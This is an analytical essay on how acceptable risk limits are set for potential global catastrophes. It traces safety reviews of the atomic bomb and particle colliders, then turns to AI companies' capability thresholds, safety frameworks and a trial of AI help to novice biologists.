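A good track record can't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 per cent.

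Ordinary forecasting contests are slow to expose a forecaster who overstates the probability of rare events, but a contest made up of such events would do so much sooner. If she gave 1 per cent to each of 1,000 unrelated events and her estimates were accurate, about ten would happen. If none did, we would have strong evidence that her estimates were too high. A more serious problem is that skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures may not carry over to predicting catastrophes caused by AI.

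Price replies to such doubts that risk managers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice. Doing nothing is also a choice, because a government that allows a technology to go ahead is acting as if the risk were below its threshold, even if no official writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, though. They favour policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

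Their case against restrictions depends on a view about liberty as well as on the unreliability of the numbers. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. For the same reason, they examine at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk but treat the reasons for underestimating it as outside their subject. Someone who thought that governments' first duty was to protect people from being killed might accept every criticism of the forecasts and still put the burden of proof on the developers.

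They also claim that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay, and the objection is fair unless that defense avoids relying on similar guesses.

How much the difference between these estimates matters depends on the policy. Requiring companies to report serious accidents is a small burden and could be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.38 or 12 per cent. A long moratorium might be justified at 12 per cent but not at 0.38. No forecaster can yet show which figure is closer to the truth, so a government considering a moratorium has to decide whether it would rather risk imposing one unnecessarily or failing to impose one that was needed.

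## Safety reviews of the atomic bomb and particle colliders

Physicists who have had to judge whether a bomb or an experiment might destroy the Earth could calculate much of the answer from known laws, whereas people who forecast an AI catastrophe have no accepted theory of how one would happen. The physicists still had to decide how sure they needed to be, and their papers, letters and interviews show a good deal about who made that decision and how.

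### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb fused some of them, and the energy released heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did the calculations. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

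Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after the first test. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the three compared how fast fusing nitrogen heats the surrounding gas with how fast the gas loses energy through X-rays, which its hot electrons give off and which escape through the air. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the X-rays remove it. They concluded that the losses would always be greater, and they called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reports that even at 11 billion degrees, hundreds of times hotter than a bomb, the loss was a thousand times the gain.

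Teller and his colleagues did not claim to have settled the question. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, and nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that they allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and called for further work. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, without telling the physicists who used it what the data were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

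### Compton's three in a million

Rudner wondered in 1953 what probability of safety the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded, and six years later the writer Pearl Buck published what looked like an answer. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. (Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower.)

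Bethe rejected the figure when it resurfaced in 1975. He wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he instead told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since Compton never corrected Buck's article. But Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it, and the 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability.

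Even if Compton invented the estimate, he may have been sincere about the limit. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths. If the bomb was likely to save a million lives by shortening the war, and only people already alive count, the formula *B*/(*B* + *L*) would allow a risk of about 1 in 2,300. Compton's limit was very strict by that standard, but it was very lax if the loss includes Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, because three in a million of those is 30 billion. Buck also quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind, which suggests a limit of zero. Compton had apparently chosen a limit for everyone on Earth, during a secret project, without deciding which losses to count.

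Bethe didn't need a limit on acceptable risk, because he was completely certain at the time of the first test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He told Horgan that he worried instead about whether a part he had helped to design would work. If the physics is right, the bomb meets any standard of safety against ignition that anyone could propose, and the remaining risk is that the physics is wrong. According to Bethe, Compton had not seen the calculations, so he had to judge how far to trust the people who had done them. Compton may have been expressing that trust when he gave the figure "three in a million", although it sounds like a result in physics.

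### The killer strangelet

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another possibility, the strangelet. Newspapers took it up even though he had called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report on the possible disasters.

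Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some theorists have speculated that matter containing many quarks of a third kind, called strange, might be more stable. A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of this matter. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because electrons would surround it as they do any other nucleus. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nearby nucleus, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then attract another nucleus. In the worst case, this would continue until the strangelet had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

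For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, and small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm and be most stable with a negative charge. A collision of gold nuclei would have to be able to make a strangelet, which would then have to come to rest in ordinary matter without breaking up. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the committee's revised report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt each of the first four conditions. For example, strangelets would be cold and fragile, so collisions as hot as these are unlikely to produce them.

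### What the Moon and the stars can show

The committee also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include iron nuclei that have been striking iron in the Moon's surface for about 5 billion years. The committee estimated that the Moon has survived about 2 × 10²² such collisions at RHIC's energy, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years.

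The comparison is imperfect because RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly and come to rest, while one made on the Moon would usually be moving so fast that it would break up in the lunar soil. To allow for this, the committee assumed that a strangelet was a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC, which reduces the Moon's collision history to the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ RHIC collisions. If the chance of a dangerous strangelet were greater than 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ per collision, we would expect at least one to have destroyed the Moon by now. Multiplying that chance by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the risk from running the collider for ten years.

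Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, thought the Moon might be useless as evidence because a strangelet created there would be moving fast. They instead considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which could leave a strangelet nearly at rest. It would drift with the surrounding gas until the gas formed a star, and would then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were raising that rate by more than half. From this they derived an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk from ten years of RHIC. If strangelets consumed stars and planets very slowly, the bound would be a hundred times weaker.

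The table shows both groups' bounds as given in the corrected 2015 version of Kent's paper, which omits the committee's fourth case. The last column shows each bound multiplied by 6 billion, roughly the world's population in 2000.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
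| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | – |
| Supernovae, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

The committee gave the most weight to the first row, because its members believed that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was heavy enough. If the comparison must match RHIC's conditions exactly, the Moon's survival provides no bound on the risk. The supernova bound also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could do harm at RHIC without ever destroying a star.

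Kent stresses that these are upper bounds, not estimates, so they are consistent with any lower risk, including zero. The lunar bounds are also weaker than they look, because even if the risk were exactly at the bound, the Moon would have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. A bound with the usual 95 per cent confidence would be about three times higher, by the rule of three.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

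The first version of the committee's report gave lunar bounds ten times higher than those in the table. For iron at RHIC's energy, the bound was about 1 in 10,000, which the committee said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a limit on the chance of destroying the Earth.

In a note added in 2015 he suggests how four distinguished physicists came to write this. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster by an enormous margin. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, cosmic rays would have made only about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and the Moon's survival would be unremarkable. The committee seems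 to have measured its margin from certain destruction instead of from an acceptable risk.

Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk is 2 in a billion per year. At that rate, we would expect one catastrophe in 500 million years, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent.

After Kent's criticism, the committee removed the reassuring description. In the revised report, it does not attempt to decide what upper limit on the probability of a disaster is acceptable, or to weigh that probability against the disaster's severity. This looks like the division of labour that Jeffrey recommended, but nobody else seems to have chosen a limit. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and as far as he knew, Brookhaven never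 asked the government to reconsider. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

The committee still judged what was acceptable. Immediately after declining to set a limit, Jaffe and colleagues write that physics excludes a dangerous event "beyond any reasonable level of concern", and they see no reason to delay the collider. To reach that conclusion, they had to decide which levels of concern are reasonable, and they did so without giving a number.

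### Kent's limits

Kent argues that we should test a bound on the risk by asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million risk of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. He thinks no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would set the limit at about ten deaths or fewer. If people are averse to large losses, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number.

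De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population of the world. But Kent was answering people who said that the bound alone was reassuring enough, and the multiplication is fair for that purpose. De Rújula's objection would have been reasonable if Kent had claimed that RHIC would kill 120 people on average, because a decision-maker should use the best estimate of the risk, which may be far below the bound.

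He then looked for a stricter standard in existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million per year. Kent reads this as a limit on accidents that would typically kill about five people:

1. One in a million per year × 5 deaths = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year.
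2. 5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 6 billion people ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

A policy that treated a global catastrophe at least as strictly would therefore keep its probability well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The supernova bound is about two million times higher. Kent roughly estimates that counting future people would raise the loss to 10¹⁷ lives, which would lower the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

The calculation shows how far the physicists' idea of safety was from one official standard, but it doesn't establish that 10⁻¹⁵ is the right limit. It assumes that the Board cared about the expected number of deaths. If the Board aimed to protect each exposed person equally, the same rule would allow a risk of one in a million per year to everyone on Earth, a billion times Kent's limit. The figure also leaves out the experiment's benefits. Kent admits that this criticism is partly fair, but replies that the 120-death comparison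 already allows for the benefits, since people would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for RHIC however much they valued its discoveries. That reply works for the comparison but not for the limit he took from nuclear waste, where the benefits are different and so is what must be given up for extra safety.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, a new risk is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid impact big enough to threaten human extinction, which has a probability of perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent answers that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. More physics could not settle whether to use this test or Kent's. The supernova bound of 2 in a billion per year exceeds the asteroid test's limit by a factor of about two, and Kent's by a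 factor of two million.

Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. He also suggested starting with smaller experiments that would test the relevant physics and tighten the bounds on the risk. This could delay or rule out some research, which he thought worth accepting.

### The reply that theory is enough

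The committee's main answer was that the bounds did not matter much, because several independent theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong before RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet. In one model, which the committee thought greatly overstated the danger, the chance of producing a typical negative strangelet during RHIC's lifetime was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, far below even Kent's strictest limit. The committee added that inventing an odd property of strangelets to get around the lunar bound does not make strangelets any more likely.

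This is a strong reply, because a shortage of comparable natural events weakens a bound without giving any reason to think the feared event is possible. Kent accepts that the reply may be defensible, and in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he says that flaws in the bounds do not affect the theoretical arguments. He objects that Brookhaven had publicised a different argument.

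The experts disagreed about how much theory could prove. Dar and colleagues also thought it very hard to imagine how RHIC could make a strangelet, but they wrote that physicists could not settle the question theoretically with the tools they had, so they relied on astronomical evidence. The committee trusted theory and regarded the worst-case assumptions behind the supernova bound as contrived. Both groups concluded that RHIC was safe, but anyone who shared both groups' doubts would have had very little basis for that conclusion. The figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ also leaves out the much larger chance that the model is wrong.

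### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, faced similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), mainly about black holes. The legal scholar Eric Johnson traces the argument in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams calculated that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN panel replied in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. The next year a respected physicist questioned the theory behind it, and CERN commissioned more work.

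The resulting review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), was written by five physicists, four of them from CERN's own theory division. They still expect black holes to evaporate, but they add arguments that do not depend on it. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth, equivalent to running the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times. Speed is again a problem, because a fast black hole from a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth if it had no electric charge, while a slow one from the LHC might stay. White dwarfs and neutron stars, however, are dense enough to stop the fast ones. If space-time has five or six dimensions that matter at this scale, trapped black holes would have destroyed such stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. If it has seven or more,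 a black hole would take billions of years to harm the Earth.

For strangelets, the review could use several years of RHIC data that the 1999 committee had lacked. The particles that RHIC produced behaved as though they came from a very hot source, which supports the view that strangelets would not survive, and their speeds supported the committee's assumptions about the Moon. This evidence mattered because Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC, which would weaken their ten-year bound to about 1 in 1,000. They noted that the bound would return to its earlier strength if iron nuclei were as good as lead at making strangelets. RHIC's results thus helped to show that the LHC was safe, as Kent's step-by-step approach would suggest, but nobody could have used them to decide whether to switch on RHIC.

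The review by Ellis and colleagues concludes that black holes from the LHC present "no conceivable danger", but gives neither a probability of disaster nor an upper limit on it. Johnson argues that CERN had learned from the trouble over RHIC to avoid such numbers. CERN's chief scientific officer told the *New Yorker* that officials were instructed to say that the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, the physicist John Ellis got him to state that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. The wording also grew stronger from one group to the next. A technical paper behind the review found no risk "of any significance", the review found no conceivable danger, and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee called the review "proof".

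Physicists have legitimate reasons to avoid giving a number. Readers easily mistake a bound for an estimate, and an invented figure can circulate for a long time, as Compton's three in a million did. But when physicists say the risk is "zero", the public can't see what standard they applied. CERN published its calculations and assumptions, so other physicists could check them, which was more useful than a figure nobody could justify. It would have been more accurate to say that the known arguments rule out a disaster unless certain well-tested theories are wrong, and to name those theories.

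### How a court could judge

Courts can generally stop an activity that endangers life. In 1946 an American appeals court sided with a railway against a coal company whose mining might have made the tracks subside, declaring that it would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Applied literally, that rule would forbid both mines and railways, since both carry some risk of death. A judge who prefers to weigh costs and benefits has other difficulties with an experiment like the LHC. The discoveries have no price, and nearly all the experts who could estimate the danger have some connection with the project. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists do research there. The experiment is also meant to discover some of the facts needed to assess its safety, such as whether space has extra dimensions.

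Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine the people and the reasoning behind a safety assessment instead of trying to redo the physics. He suggests they ask whether the assessors' careers depend on the answer, what their colleagues expect of them, and how complicated the argument is. A long argument with many choices of data and assumptions leaves more room for bias than simple arithmetic does. By these standards he finds reasons to be sceptical of CERN's review. He cites Ellis's remark to a magazine in 2010 that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion", although Ellis also said that CERN owed the community a demonstration that its arguments were sound.

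Johnson's second suggestion is to compare what experts say about their own experiments with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall has written that the risk from black holes at the LHC is negligible. But when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that unlikely events need attention if their effects would be large enough, and that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. Johnson thinks the same warnings apply to physicists, and Randall admits she doesn't quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts. The comparison is useful for finding questions to put to a witness, but it proves less than he suggests. It can be consistent to trust physicists more than bankers, because physicists have tested the laws they rely on far more thoroughly than bankers had tested their models.

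The same caution applies to his first suggestion. CERN's explanations may have changed because the people giving them had decided on the answer in advance, or because they found a fault in an argument and corrected it. Johnson accepts that the changes do not show the LHC to be dangerous. A judge who learns that every reviewer had a stake in the experiment still doesn't know how likely a disaster is, but she has a good reason to want more evidence. She could order a delay while physicists from outside the project, or scientists from neighbouring fields, check the calculations. A permanent ban would need more justification, and she could not use either of Johnson's methods to determine how much doubt would justify one.

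## Evidence and risk thresholds for advanced AI

Physicists could at least calculate an upper bound on the risk from a collider, even though nobody had chosen an acceptable limit to compare it with. Companies that build advanced AI usually have neither. They test what a model can do, and if it can do something dangerous, they add safeguards or withhold it. This procedure involves value judgments, because someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to matter and what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

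### Capabilities as a stand-in for risk

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan writes that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and that developers must then show that their products are safe enough.

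AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold names an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards once a model has it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared these with risk thresholds, such as a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They thought risk thresholds were more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of the risk are unreliable. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

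Suppose a company decides that the help its model gives novices should cause no more than 100 expected deaths a year. It expects 50 novices a year to try to make a weapon, and each success to kill 10,000 people. The model may then raise each novice's chance of success by at most 1 in 5,000, because 50 × 1/5,000 × 10,000 = 100. If only five novices would try, the maximum increase would be 1 in 500. A company that publishes only a description such as "substantial help" conceals both its value judgment about acceptable deaths and its factual estimate of how many people would try. Ziosi and colleagues similarly object that capability thresholds often leave out circumstances outside the model, such as who might misuse it, and that safeguards are harder to justify when they are not tied to a specific kind of harm.

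Koessler and colleagues identified three normative trade-offs in setting a risk threshold, including the ratio of false negatives to false positives. This ratio follows from the formula *B*/(*B* + *L*). If a company holds back every model that has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, it will hold back about 49 safe models for each dangerous one. That is reasonable only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 49 times as bad as withholding a safe one. A company with a capability threshold makes the same trade-off, possibly without noticing, when it decides how well a model must do on a test before the safeguards apply.

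### Limits without numbers

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, graded them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that an outsider could check.

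These grades measure what companies have promised in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Three of the graders had helped write the proposal that the criteria came from. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

A company that never states a risk limit still accepts some level of risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company's choice of safeguards implies such a level, but outsiders then find it difficult to examine. The law may discourage companies from being precise. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a company that has promised only to "consider" a pause is unlikely to violate that promise.

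Experts agree much more on the need for limits than on how to justify them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from autumn 2024 in which 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further before deploying it if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
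| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on limits in other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

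The methods in the table could produce very different limits. If a government applied the British nuclear figure of 1 in 10,000 per year to a disaster that could kill everyone, it would tolerate about 800,000 expected deaths a year. The nuclear industry never meant the figure for that purpose, and respondents tended to agree (0.82) that limits from other industries may not suit AI.

Respondents were neutral about a strict rule mainly because they thought risk estimates were too unreliable. This is a reasonable worry, but a threshold that triggers only further examination doesn't establish when a company should stop. Respondents from the private sector were less supportive than others of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08 against 0.70). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had a built-in bias because it never asked whether thresholds were a good idea.

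Other proposals aim to make the limits comparable or more cautious. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts to work on standard tiers of risk, because companies' differing schemes made developers hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute (2025) proposed tiers with stricter standards for potentially riskier systems. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advocate "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, and would err on the side of safety when data are scarce. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit this margin.

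A margin of safety can cause the double counting that MacGillivray warned about. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 per cent of a set of tasks, and tests may understate its ability by 10 points. To allow for this, the company adds safeguards at a score of 50 per cent. If its evaluators also add 10 points to every score before reporting it, the safeguards start at a measured 40 per cent, a threshold nobody chose. A company can avoid this by publishing the unadjusted score and stating the margin separately.

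### A trial that found no significant effect

AI models do very well on written tests of biology, but making a virus also requires laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with that work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how a biologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

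The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The trial found no evidence that AI helps beginners through the whole sequence, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per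 cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would have required more than 300 people in each group.

Suppose an official thought beforehand that there was a 30 per cent chance that AI doubled the odds of success and a 70 per cent chance that it made no difference. If she learned only that the result was not significant, she should use Bayes' rule to lower the 30 per cent to about 22. If she also learned the actual counts, which show that slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, she should lower it to about 15 per cent. She should be less worried than before, but she still has a lot to worry about if the harm could be very large.

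Hong and colleagues then used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through the steps of each task, even where they didn't finish more often.

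Concluding from the main result that AI gives beginners no help risks a false negative, but announcing that AI makes them 1.42 times as likely to succeed risks a false positive. Under the same model, there is about a one in seven chance that AI makes no difference or hinders them. Hong and colleagues describe the likely effect as modest and treat increases above 2.6 times as ruled out. Whether 2.6 times is modest depends on what the beginners are making. Suppose that without AI there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a beginner releasing a virus that kills 10 million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the ratio for laboratory tasks carried over to attacks, 1.42 would add 420 expected deaths a year and 2.62 would add 1,620.

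In one task, 68.8 per cent of participants with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without it. The *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large in AI's favour if AI had no effect, was 0.059, just above the conventional 5 per cent threshold for significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7 per cent with AI and 62.5 per cent without it, and the *p*-value was 0.025. Anyone who reports only whether the result was significant will therefore give opposite answers depending on how they treat the people who dropped out.

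The trial is evidence against the largest fears. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. At the predicted rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and many participants had trouble getting good answers from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

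The official who ended up at 15 per cent can't decide what to do from that figure alone. Suppose that releasing the model without safeguards would do a net harm of 50 units if AI doubles the odds of success, while safeguards would do legitimate biologists 1 unit of harm if it doesn't. By the formula, she should release the model without safeguards only if the probability is below 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so she should keep the safeguards. If the only alternative were to shelve the model, at a loss of 20 units, the threshold would be 20/70, or about 29 per cent, and she should allow the release, even though the same trial would justify safeguards.

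### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Companies have already acted on evidence this inconclusive. In July 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's framework rates a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to the system card, the company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but as a precaution it treated the system as High and activated the corresponding safeguards.

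In effect, OpenAI had reversed the burden of proof. Under an ordinary reading of the framework, safeguards would apply only after someone showed that the model was dangerous, but under the precautionary reading they apply unless someone shows that it isn't. This makes sense if the safeguards' drawbacks are small compared with the harm they might prevent, which is probably true of a filter that blocks some questions about viruses. It would make less sense for a rule that stopped the company from releasing anything.

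In August 2026, OpenAI used similar language about a more expensive decision. It announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber abilities in its framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not under stricter controls. It rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, with the full cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers. OpenAI therefore restricted internal work before it had concluded that Astra was Critical, and it did not withhold the model entirely once it had.

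Taken literally, "cannot rule out" sets no standard, because nobody can completely rule out anything about a complicated system. A company that uses the phrase must mean that the probability of a dangerous ability is above some level, but readers can't tell whether that level is 1 per cent or 40 per cent. If the company gives the same rating to models that have shown a dangerous ability and models that might have one, readers also can't tell how dangerous a given model is. The company could solve this by publishing its probability that the model has the ability and the probability at which it adds safeguards.

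Anthropic separates some of these judgments by using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it made a separate finding on each for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The second threshold concerns novel weapons, which could be more destructive. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the second threshold. The two statements are consistent if this help is not enough to make a novel weapon. But a reader who thought any significant help to such actors was intolerable could accept Anthropic's evidence and still want a lower threshold.

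A company with two thresholds can require different evidence for each. It might add filters on a mere suspicion that a model could help with known weapons, but require stronger evidence before withholding the model entirely. If novel weapons could kill a hundred times as many people, the probability needed to justify an equally burdensome safeguard should be about a hundred times lower. A higher standard of proof for the second threshold, which covers novel weapons, is therefore justified only if the response to crossing it is also much more burdensome.

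### Whether rivals should affect the threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for this. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause may do little to protect anyone and may leave a less careful company with the most advanced systems. A decision should be judged by the loss it would cause, which could be small even when the model is dangerous.

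Every company can reason that releasing its model will do no further harm because a competitor will release one anyway. Suppose that two companies would each gain 10 units by releasing a model. If either releases one, the expected loss to the public is 30 units, and a second release adds nothing to it. Each company expects the other to go ahead, so both release their models. Together they gain 20 units, while the public's expected loss is 30. Both are right about the evidence and about what the other will do. To avoid this outcome, they would have to agree to pause together, or a government would have to make them.

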